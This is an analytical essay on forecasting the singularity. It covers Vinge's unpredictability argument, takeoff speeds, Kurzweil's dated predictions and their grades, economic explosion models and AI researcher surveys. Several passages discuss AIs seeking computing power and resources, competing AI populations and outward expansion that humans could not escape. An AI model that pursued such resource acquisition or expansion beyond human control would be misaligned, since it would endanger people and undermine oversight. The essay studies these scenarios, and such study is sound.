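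By 1998 Vinge thought software was the most likely barrier. Half in jest, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold increase in hardware would then add the same amount of effectiveness. Even if something like this is true, AI could still reach the human level, because hardware has grown exponentially and the logarithm of an exponential rises in a straight line. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released about four years apart, training compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to 1 million, after allowing for better algorithms. Those five or six tenfold steps led from barely coherent answers to a useful assistant. Vinge's law would be a bigger obstacle to an intelligence explosion, which requires the gains to speed up.

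A forecaster who sees these signs can rule out an early stall but cannot tell which of the later stages is coming. Vinge wrote that technological progress without superhuman minds would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to the pseudo-singularity in the list of stages. Machines would take over skilled work and biological methods would succeed in that case as well as in an intelligence explosion.

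### Hard and soft takeoffs

In the 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that whether foresight and planning make any difference may depend on how fast the transition happens. He described a hard takeoff as taking a few hundred hours and a soft takeoff as taking decades, or perhaps more than a century. By 2005 he had lowered both figures. He wrote that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, while a transition lasting years counted as soft. People might still be arguing about when a soft takeoff had begun and ended.

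The speed of a takeoff matters because it affects how much forecasters can learn from their mistakes. If a takeoff lasts twenty years, someone who revises a forecast every year has twenty chances to correct it, and governments have time to try a policy and drop it. A takeoff of 300 hours lasts only twelve and a half days, so any plan for it has to be right beforehand and based on evidence from a period when nothing similar had happened. Vinge compared such an event to an avalanche, which a small disturbance can trigger. He thought the worst version would come from an arms race, in which two countries might go through the equivalent of decades of espionage in the last few hours.

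Vinge considered a very fast transition likely but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be far safer. In 1993 he had expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic". Instead, each generation of language models has been useful before the next one arrived, so a sudden awakening from nothing now seems unlikely. A fast final phase is still possible, since progress could be gradual until AI takes over research and then speed up.

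A soft takeoff would give people more time to watch AI develop, but by the end they would still face minds far more capable than their own. Vinge's other reason for doubting foresight depends on that gap in ability, so it would apply at any speed of takeoff.

### The argument for opacity

Vinge stated his conclusion most strongly in a 1995 interview with the magazine *Wired*, now in Elon University's archive of predictions. He said there that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". His reasons are scattered over several texts, but they fit together roughly as follows:

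1. People forecast human affairs by using what they know about how people think and what people can do.
2. After the threshold, minds more intelligent than ours will make most of the discoveries and decisions.
3. People cannot work out in advance what a much more intelligent mind will think of.
4. So people cannot predict what those minds will do.
5. The state of the world will depend mostly on what those minds do.
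6. So people cannot predict the state of the world.

Vinge supported step 3 mainly by analogy. He compared the rise of superhuman minds to the rise of humans among the animals, and our chances of understanding them to a goldfish's chances of understanding us. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on these ideas for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, so he was surprised that this group objected most often to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

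Hanson himself objected that the goldfish is a bad comparison. He argued that once a creature has reached the human level of thought, it can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had come to think that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no larger than that of a human mind, so that the whole creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He still leaned intuitively toward the strong claim, but he was ready to defend a milder one, that progress after the threshold would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. In a follow-up message headed *Singularity*, Hanson found it hard to object to that wording and turned to timing.

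Hanson's point weakens the analogy more than it weakens step 3. Understanding an idea when someone explains it is much easier than thinking of it first. Many mathematicians can follow proofs they could never have found, and people might likewise be able to understand a superhuman mind's inventions afterward but not forecast them.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Even if steps 1 to 5 are all correct, step 6 does not follow from them. The usual counterexample is chess. A weak player cannot say which moves a much stronger opponent will make, because anyone who could do that reliably could play just as well. But the weak player can be nearly certain of losing. Chess ratings make this precise. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

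1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 200 points this gives 76%, for 400 points 91%, and for 800 points 99%. A larger gap makes the result easier to predict, even though the moves become harder to predict.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers could not predict its individual moves, only that it would try to win. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" in such cases. This differs from the unpredictability of noise, since someone who picks chess moves at random is also hard to predict but loses.

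The forecast works only if we know what the stronger player is trying to achieve and the rules leave room for better play to matter. Hutter's example of a game without that room is tic-tac-toe, which a good human player already plays perfectly, so even a superintelligence could not beat them. Chess also has fixed rules that both sides know, whereas an AI acting in the world might exploit facts about physics or human psychology that nobody has discovered yet. That makes its methods harder to foresee but probably makes its success more likely, because it has more ways to win.

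Yampolskiy's own conclusion is less optimistic. He offers a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

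The proof succeeds only if "predict" means predicting every decision, exactly and without help. A beginner can foresee some of a grandmaster's moves, for instance when only one move is legal, without being a grandmaster. Someone with a copy of a chess program can also learn its next move by running the copy, without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy has an answer to this second point, since he cites work showing that there is no faster way to learn what some programs will do than to run them. A forecaster in 2026 can't use this method anyway, because there is no superintelligence to copy.

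The proof does not rule out statistical prediction. A person who guesses 60% of a machine's decisions correctly cannot play as well as the machine, so no contradiction arises. Yampolskiy acknowledges that unpredictability does not make "better-than-random statistical analysis" impossible. The proof also allows prediction from goals, because knowing that a chess program will win does not enable anyone to play like it. Yampolskiy also mentions a result about simple computer models of physical processes. Some of these models can be predicted in detail only by running them, but researchers could predict their large-scale behavior with a simpler model that left out the details.

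The argument does rule out predicting the steps an AI would take to reach a goal, and those steps matter. Most goals can be reached in many ways, and Yampolskiy thinks that most of those ways have harmful side effects. Even if we knew for certain that an AI would wipe out a disease, we would not know which experiments it would run, what it would build, or whom it would persuade along the way. The moves in a chess game hardly matter once it is over, but we would have to live with everything the AI did.

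### Predicting the goals

A forecast of the result depends on knowing the goal, and Vinge's critics had two different ideas about how to find it.

In *Singularity and Predictability*, his contribution to the 1998 discussion, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that because people will create the first superintelligence, or perhaps become it, they should be able to influence its values. With advanced technology, the superintelligence would be able to make the world conform to those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the time comes, and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each of them. Bostrom called these end states attractors and predicted that the world would probably settle into one of them.

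This usefully turns a question about superhuman minds into one about human beings. But it works only if the builders give the AI the values they intend and the AI pursues those values as far as it can. Much of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains how difficult the first condition would be to meet. Even if both conditions were met and we knew that an AI wanted as much happiness as possible, we would still be far from able to describe the world it would create.

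Hutter looks instead to competition. He imagines a society of many AIs that can build more AIs and share a limited supply of computing power. Those that seek more of it will tend to get more and spread, while the others die out. Eventually most of the population will be AIs that compete for resources, largely regardless of what their first builders wanted. Bostrom had similarly expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behavior of independent, competing superintelligences. Such forecasts can be made without knowing anyone's intentions, just as a biologist can predict that bacteria will evolve resistance to a drug.

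The two methods apply to different futures. If a single AI becomes dominant, it has no competitors for selection to act on, and its original goals determine what happens. If there are many AIs, the values of any one builder may soon stop mattering. Hutter adds that a society that is tightly regulated, or that behaves as a single mind, could be quite different from the competitive one he describes, and more peaceful. A forecaster therefore has to know how many independent AIs there will be before choosing a method, and neither argument can be used to predict that number.

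Both methods support the more limited prediction that an AI is likely to seek computing power and energy, whether its builders or its competitors shaped it, because these resources are useful for almost any goal. Yampolskiy thinks that final goals could be completely arbitrary, but he expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to share these intermediate ones. He quotes an example from Arbital, a website on AI theory. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables were meant to carry power efficiently, even if we didn't know what the power was for.

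### What observers would see

Checking a forecast of an intelligence explosion could also be difficult. Hutter argues that an explosion might be hard to recognize even while it was happening. He considers a society of software minds and compares what ordinary people outside it would see with what the minds inside it would experience.

If the explosion is directed inward, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers, and the insiders soon think and act too fast for people to follow. For a while outsiders can record events and replay them slowly, but they fall further and further behind. If the insiders run a million times faster than we do, one hour of their activity takes about 114 years to watch at normal speed. Eventually outsiders can measure only crude physical quantities such as heat. The data might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information does.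 Hutter doubts that people would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

An outward explosion would be easier to notice. More and more matter would turn into computers, and people would compete for resources with minds that were better at it. They might flee at first, but the expansion could eventually approach the speed of light, making escape impossible.

The insiders might notice even less than the outsiders. If extra computing power speeds up their minds and their surroundings equally, they notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra power is used to add more minds of the same kind, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society as a whole might. Insiders can observe an explosion only if the extra power makes individuals better at thinking.

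Hutter calls these cases caricatures, and a real transition would probably mix them. While the two sides were in contact, people might also judge the insiders by their products without following their thoughts, just as a person can test a new drug or check a mathematical proof without knowing how anyone found it. Even so, the cases show that forecasting speed is different from forecasting intelligence. A prediction of a millionfold increase in computing speed could be exactly right without any mind having become more intelligent.

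### Physical limits on the far side

Some predictions about the world after the singularity require no insight into superhuman minds, because they concern what no mind could do. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 critics, proposed using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity people might attain any goal they could state and objectively measure, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach. The speed of light limits how fast any civilization can spread, and Hutter expects physics to prevent infinite computation in a finite time.

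Intelligence may have a ceiling. Hutter uses a mathematical measure that scores any agent between zero and one by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, and although no real computer could run it, real agents could get closer and closer to it. Nobody knows how close humans already are to the maximum. Hutter doubts that we are close but cannot rule it out. If we were, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us without being incomprehensible.

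Arguments from physics assume that we have the physics right. Arbital points out that people in the tenth century could not have set reliable limits on the twentieth, and asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. As a partial answer, it suggests that the absence of alien visitors would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible. This evidence is fairly weak, but it does not depend on our theories being complete.

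### From an intelligence explosion to an industrial one

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organization Forethought, expect an intelligence explosion to lead to a technology explosion, which would then lead to an industrial explosion.

The technology explosion follows from a large increase in research effort. They use a standard model from economics, in which S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant:

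growth rate of A = α · S^0.75 / A^2.4

The 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the 2.4 for new ideas becoming harder to find. Research effort now grows by about 4% a year, which in the model produces technological progress of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times faster, research effort must first rise 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep pace with the increasing difficulty, a further 29-fold rise over ten years. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires about 620 times as much research effort.

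*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI would supply far more than that. In its conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after it matches the human total. That is an increase of about ten-million-fold, which yields more than 300 years of progress in the model. In the aggressive case, effort grows 25-fold a year.

Physical experiments are the main difficulty, since AI cannot complete a drug trial by thinking. The paper therefore gives thinking a weight of 70% in research and physical inputs 30%, and finds that research effort must then grow about 43% faster to sustain the same progress. But this formula lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of experiments. In a less favorable version, which the paper also reports, progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The same ten-millionfold increase then makes progress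 only slightly more than ten times faster, even before ideas become harder to find, and the paper concedes that the case "no longer seems clear". It still considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, provided that nobody agrees to slow down. No one has data on research in which thinking has outgrown experiments by a factor of a million, so the choice between the formulas is largely a guess.

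Their forecast of which fields will speed up most is better supported. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology should accelerate sooner than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. AI's most striking research results so far have come in mathematics and computer science, as we would expect.

The industrial explosion would begin when robots could replace human manual labor as well as human guidance. Factories could then build more factories and robots without waiting for workers. People would have to help build the first capable robots, so the start would be fairly gradual. In one illustration, automated factories take two years to copy themselves and spend three quarters of their capacity on doing so, which doubles their number about every two and a half years. In another, a robot that costs $100,000 and works five times the hours of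 a $50,000-a-year employee pays for itself in under six months. This assumes that the work keeps its present value, but a large supply of robots would probably make it cheaper. One proposed outer limit is the growth rate of fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week.

The energy supply roughly limits how far industry can grow. Humanity uses about 0.01% as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, so an industry that ran on that sunlight could grow by a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. That growth would take about 33 years at two and a half years per doubling, less than seven years at six months per doubling, and about three months at the fruit fly's pace. Solar farms in space could raise the limit more than a billionfold.

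## Kurzweil's dated forecasts and how they have fared

Vinge used progress in computer hardware to justify a 25-year window. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who developed early reading machines for the blind and speech recognition systems, used the same progress to predict specific years, with human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He also published more than a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019, and others have graded both sets.

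### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argued that both speed up over time. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next. Engineers design new computers on the ones they already have, for example.
2. As a technology becomes better value for money, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.
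3. Any one approach, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, eventually reaches its limits. Its progress follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens.
4. A new paradigm then takes over, and overall growth continues.

For evidence, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They belonged to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

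Kurzweil thought technology as a whole was following the same pattern, with the overall rate of progress doubling every decade. There is no agreed way to measure that rate, so his dates depend on computation per dollar, which is much easier to measure.

### A model of the growth

Sandberg sets out the simple model behind the law. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

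V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

This matches the version of Moravec's model in which speed is proportional to knowledge, and it gives ordinary exponential growth at a constant rate, c₁c₂. To make the rate rise, Kurzweil added N, the amount of money that people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially by itself:

dW/dt = c₁c₂·N·W

If N doubles every ten years, the growth rate doubles every ten years too, for instance from 20% a year to 40% and then 80%. This is double exponential growth. Both Kurzweil and Sandberg print a solution in which W grows like e raised to the power of Ct², but that is a mistake, because the growth rate would then rise by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling. The mistake doesn't affect the dates. Kurzweil took those from a separate formula, fitted to the twentieth-century machines, which does have the double exponential form:

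calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000 and 10^16 in 2023.

Sandberg asks why spending on computers should grow independently of technology, when better technology makes the economy richer and so allows more spending. If spending rose with even a small power of knowledge, the model would reach infinity at a finite date, as Solomonoff's does. Kurzweil had discussed this with Moravec and Vinge. He argued that a network of n people is worth n × log n, because its value to each person rises only with the logarithm of its size. This growth is double exponential and never becomes infinite at a finite date. He also thought infinite information too unlikely to take seriously, so his singularity is only a period when growth looks almost vertical to the people living through it.

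### From computation per dollar to 2029 and 2045

To forecast human-level AI from the curve, Kurzweil first estimated the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This assumes that the connections do nearly all the brain's computing and that nothing important happens on a finer scale. His formula then predicts that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023. If the brain estimate is ten times too low, the date is only about three years later, provided the curve holds.

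The remaining step is software. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, which *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked* reproduces, Kurzweil expected the hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030. He thought researchers would get the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), his evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. But he never showed how much understanding of the brain AI would need, or converted progress in neuroscience into a date. The 2029 forecast is therefore an extrapolation of hardware trends plus roughly ten years for software.

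The 2045 date comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. Each year's new computers will therefore add 10^26 calculations per second, about the capacity of all human brains together.
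3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
4. An increase of that size will transform human capability profoundly enough to count as a singularity.

AI Impacts asks why adding computing power equal to that of the whole human race every year, which Kurzweil forecasts for the early 2030s, would not be disruptive enough to count as the singularity. Kurzweil gives no real reason for waiting until the factor is a billion, which is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion dollars. He also treats computing power as if it were intelligence.

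This version also requires very fast growth. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about 30 doublings, or one every five months for thirteen years. If computation per dollar doubled once a year instead, it would reach 10^26 in the early 2060s, and if it doubled every two years, in the 2090s. The 2045 forecast therefore depends on growth continuing to accelerate, while the 2029 forecast could still hold if growth slowed modestly.

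### The grades for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Its graders have disagreed widely:

| Grader | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
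| A second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |

The number of statements for 2009 varies because the graders divided the same book differently. Kurzweil considered the rest of his predictions partly correct, and the volunteers could not decide about the rest of the statements they graded.

*Assessing Kurzweil* reports both volunteer assessments of the 2009 predictions, which used a five-point scale from true to false. The group that gave harsher ratings worked under looser conditions, without a random order, so its score deserves less weight. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to judge the world as of 2019 and ignore the effects of COVID-19. This mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, which was false in 2019 but briefly true for many people in 2020.

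Kurzweil's own scores are higher partly because he counted predictions he expected to come true within a couple of years. He also read his wording generously. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, defended the claim that clothing commonly contained computers partly by citing a line of jackets with pockets for gadgets. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objects that such readings make the predictions nearly impossible to disprove. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil said computers would "disappear" by 2010, but if that meant only that people would carry small devices, it had already happened when he said it.

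An outside reader can also be too strict, or may not know which products exist. *Futurist predictions*, a review of well-known futurists, gave Kurzweil only 7%, but it graded a list from Wikipedia, so its score is not directly comparable with the others. The volunteers' 42% seems the fairest figure for 2009. It is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, but far below what Kurzweil claimed.

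Kurzweil's record is more respectable the harder his predictions were. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader marked the first prediction false and the second true, but noted that the second seemed trivial and still counted equally. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing, so they succeed or fail together. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader proposed asking non-experts in advance which of a new set of predictions they accept, then comparing their results with his. Nobody did this in 1999, so we have no good baseline.

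### Which kinds of prediction did well

Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting much cheaper, but his hardware forecasts were too early. He predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012. He expected a device costing about $6,000, adjusted for inflation, to have the same power by 2019. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with a top-end Apple iMac Pro, which cost over $10,000 and was more than a thousand times too slow. That comparison is harsh, since graphics processors gave much more computing for the money, but even they fell short of his forecast by a factor of tens or hundreds.

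Kurzweil also predicted that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of hardware by 2023. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card released in 2025, provides about 1/400 of the computing power per dollar that he forecast, measured in ordinary arithmetic. In the least precise arithmetic that AI programs can use, it provides about 1/12.

*Futurist predictions* explains that engineers could have warned Kurzweil. For decades, smaller transistors had also been faster without producing more heat, but around 2000 chip designers already expected this to end. Kurzweil considered the shape of the curve but not what produced it. The long-run growth in computation per dollar is still impressive. In remarks on the page *Ray Kurzweil*, he estimates that it has grown 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939, doubling about every eighteen months.

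Kurzweil's most accurate forecasts were about AI ability. He predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observes that his forecasts for 2019 about speech recognition, live captions and machine translation came true only shortly before the deadline, and that the methods available in 1999 gave little reason to expect them. Kurzweil also foresaw that massively parallel neural networks would be widely used. In his 2001 essay, he expected computers to read and model what they had read by the 2010s, which was only a few years early.

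Kurzweil's predictions were least accurate about what people would adopt. The five predictions for 2019 that every grader marked false all involved virtual reality, such as routine three-dimensional images in phone calls and fully convincing artificial touch. A forecaster who knows what engineers can build still has to guess what people will want. For example, most office meetings could have taken place online years before 2020, but people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic stopped them.

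Kurzweil also overestimated gains in life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. According to *Futurist predictions*, the real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

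### The economic forecasts

Kurzweil also expected cheaper computing to speed up the economy. In the original version of his 2001 essay, he wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, the rate policymakers then treated as a limit. He left this forecast out of later reprints. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank FAI, growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble was starting, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also predicted shallow, short recessions, but within a decade the United States had its deepest recession since the Great Depression.

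Kurzweil also graded his economic forecast generously. He had predicted "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" up to 2009, apart from occasional corrections, and he marked this correct. But the figures he printed in support show output falling by 2.4% in 2009 and growing by an average of only 1.9% a year over the decade.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which FAI quotes at length, Kurzweil conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He attributed this to GDP leaving out most of the value of free digital products. He estimated that social media gave Americans over a trillion dollars of benefit a year while adding only $36 billion of advertising revenue to GDP. Even if we accept that figure, a trillion dollars is about 5% of American GDP, which spread over fifteen years would raise annual growth by a third of a percentage point. The forecast would still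 be wrong. FAI adds that governments cannot tax benefits nobody pays for, so such growth would not solve their budget problems.

Similar forecasts are still common. FAI quotes Elon Musk as expecting double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth in about five years, while an OpenAI employee known as Roon guessed that growth would pass 5% in 2027. To see what would count as evidence, FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and calculated the range that should contain 99% of future quarterly figures. Annualized growth of 5% in a single quarter falls within that range, so Roon could be right without AI having changed the trend. Growth of 10% falls well outside it and would be hard to explain without AI, unless it followed a recession or a similar shock.

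### The 2029 forecast in December 2026

Kurzweil defines human-level AI as a machine that can pass "a valid Turing test", according to Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*. In a Turing test, judges hold text conversations with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass by 2029. The bet is still open. Language models have passed as human in short conversations since 2025, but the bet's rules require two-hour interviews, which give a judge far more chances to catch a mistake.

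Passing the test would not by itself show that an AI is general, since it could imitate a person well and still be unable to do many jobs. In January 2026 FAI judged that a fully reliable AI remote worker was some way off, and cited forecasts of 2031 for fully automated programming and 2033 for a strong form of general AI. AI has since improved greatly, especially in mathematics and programming, but is not yet general. Kurzweil's date now looks a little early but quite possible, which is a considerable success for a forecast made in 1999.

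Kurzweil said that if a machine failed in 2029 but passed in 2033, he would lose the bet, but his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because critics like Kapor expected the achievement to take far longer. This is a reasonable reply to Kapor, but anyone who forecasts a specific year should also state a margin of error in advance, and Kurzweil did not.

PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that Kurzweil has kept both dates. The publisher, Penguin, says his new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to AI by 2045 and become a million times more intelligent.

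Kurzweil's description of 2045 has changed more than the date. In 2005 he wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence that existed when he was writing. His newer figure is a million times, and it refers to the gain in intelligence for people who merge with AI. He now expects superintelligence, which many writers would call the singularity, up to fifteen years before the event he calls by that name.

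### Objections to the curve

The physicist Theodore Modis collected major turning points in the history of life and technology from several sources and estimated how much each added to the complexity of the world. As Sandberg recounts, Modis found that a single large S-curve fitted the data best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that progress was doubling every decade. Modis replied by criticizing Kurzweil's methods and the assumption that technology is accelerating at all. He also questioned whether the sources were independent, since lists copied from one another are not separate evidence.

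The two readings are hard to tell apart. The usual equation for an S-curve is

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where X is the quantity that is growing, r sets the pace and K is the ceiling. When X is only 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of its original value, so the early part of the curve looks exponential. Halfway up, the rate has fallen by half. Lists of turning points have a further problem, which Sandberg notes: we know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, so they seem to crowd together toward the present.

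Kurzweil accepted that every paradigm follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one has always arrived in time. This had happened four times in computing by 2001. He predicted that ordinary chip-shrinking would run out by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would take over. Computation per dollar instead kept growing mainly through a shift to graphics processors and less precise arithmetic, still on silicon. This supports his general claim that engineers find another way, but four or five successful changes cannot show that the next one will come on schedule. His argument is stronger for computation, where we have measurements, than for technology as a whole.

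Kevin Kelly objects in The Technium that an exponential curve has no special point. If a quantity doubles every year, the latest year always accounts for half of its height, so the curve always seems to shoot upward at the end of the chart. If the chart is extended by ten years, the part that looked steep becomes a gentle slope, and the curve looks steep at the new end instead. Kelly applies this to Kurzweil's chart of major historical events, whose line, if continued, reaches the singularity at the present day. He argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

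Kurzweil had already conceded that the curve contains no mathematical break. His better defense is that the human brain provides a fixed level to measure against. A bank balance that doubles every year has no special point either, but it still passes a million dollars on a particular day. Kelly's objection therefore does little to weaken the 2029 forecast, which is about when machines reach the human level. It weakens the 2045 forecast more, because a billion times human capacity is no more natural a threshold than a thousand times or a trillion.

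For a long time, the most serious objection to Kurzweil's forecasts was that computing power is not the same as intelligence. Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient. Kelly adds that a mind may be able to imagine a greater intelligence without being able to build one. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot make anything more intelligent than itself.

Kurzweil predicted that brain scanning would supply the missing software, and that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would do the scanning from inside the brain. Nothing close to that exists. Developers instead trained neural networks on text, and found that performance improved fairly predictably as they used more computing power. At the rate Kurzweil estimated, a brain would perform about 2 × 10^25 calculations in thirty years, close to outside estimates of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.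 The match may be partly luck, and GPT-4 was not at the human level. Still, computing power has proved a better guide to when AI would become capable than Kurzweil's account of where the software would come from.

### Life beyond 2045

Vinge argued that nobody can foresee life after the arrival of superhuman minds. Kurzweil also found it hard to look past that point in his first book, in the 1980s, but by 2001 he had decided that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what comes after it. He expected most experience to take place in virtual reality, and machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100. He thought this intelligence would still belong to human civilization, because people would have designed it and merged with it. He also expected merging to help people understand what was happening.

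Some of these predictions have more support than others. Kurzweil's figure for the amount of computing in 2100 comes from extending the curve, though it is unsafe to extend it that far. He also wrote that superhuman minds would look after people who chose not to merge, using only a trivial part of their intelligence. That prediction depends on what such minds will want, and trends in computation per dollar are not evidence about that. Kurzweil may be right that people who merge with AI will understand the world of 2045 well, but this does not help anyone forecasting it from 2026.

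## Expert surveys and tournaments on AI milestones

Kurzweil extended a curve and relied on his own judgment for the rest. Surveys and tournaments instead combine many people's forecasts, in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. Errors cancel only if they point in different directions, so the result depends on who answers and on how the organizers word the question and combine the replies.

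### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey of four groups of experts. The typical respondent gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that the sample was unrepresentative. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. Those attendees probably thought general AI was achievable, and they were also the most likely to reply. Walsh's own survey included readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI. The readers' median date was 2039, decades earlier than the experts' date, according to *Forecasting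 Transformative AI* (2019).

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known series of surveys, which goes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey. Both surveys asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

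| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. The occupations version also asked respondents to think about particular jobs first, which may have brought to mind difficulties that the word "tasks" did not. Changing the wording moved the date by at least 69 years. The tasks date moved by 13 years between the last two surveys, during a year of dramatic progress in language models.

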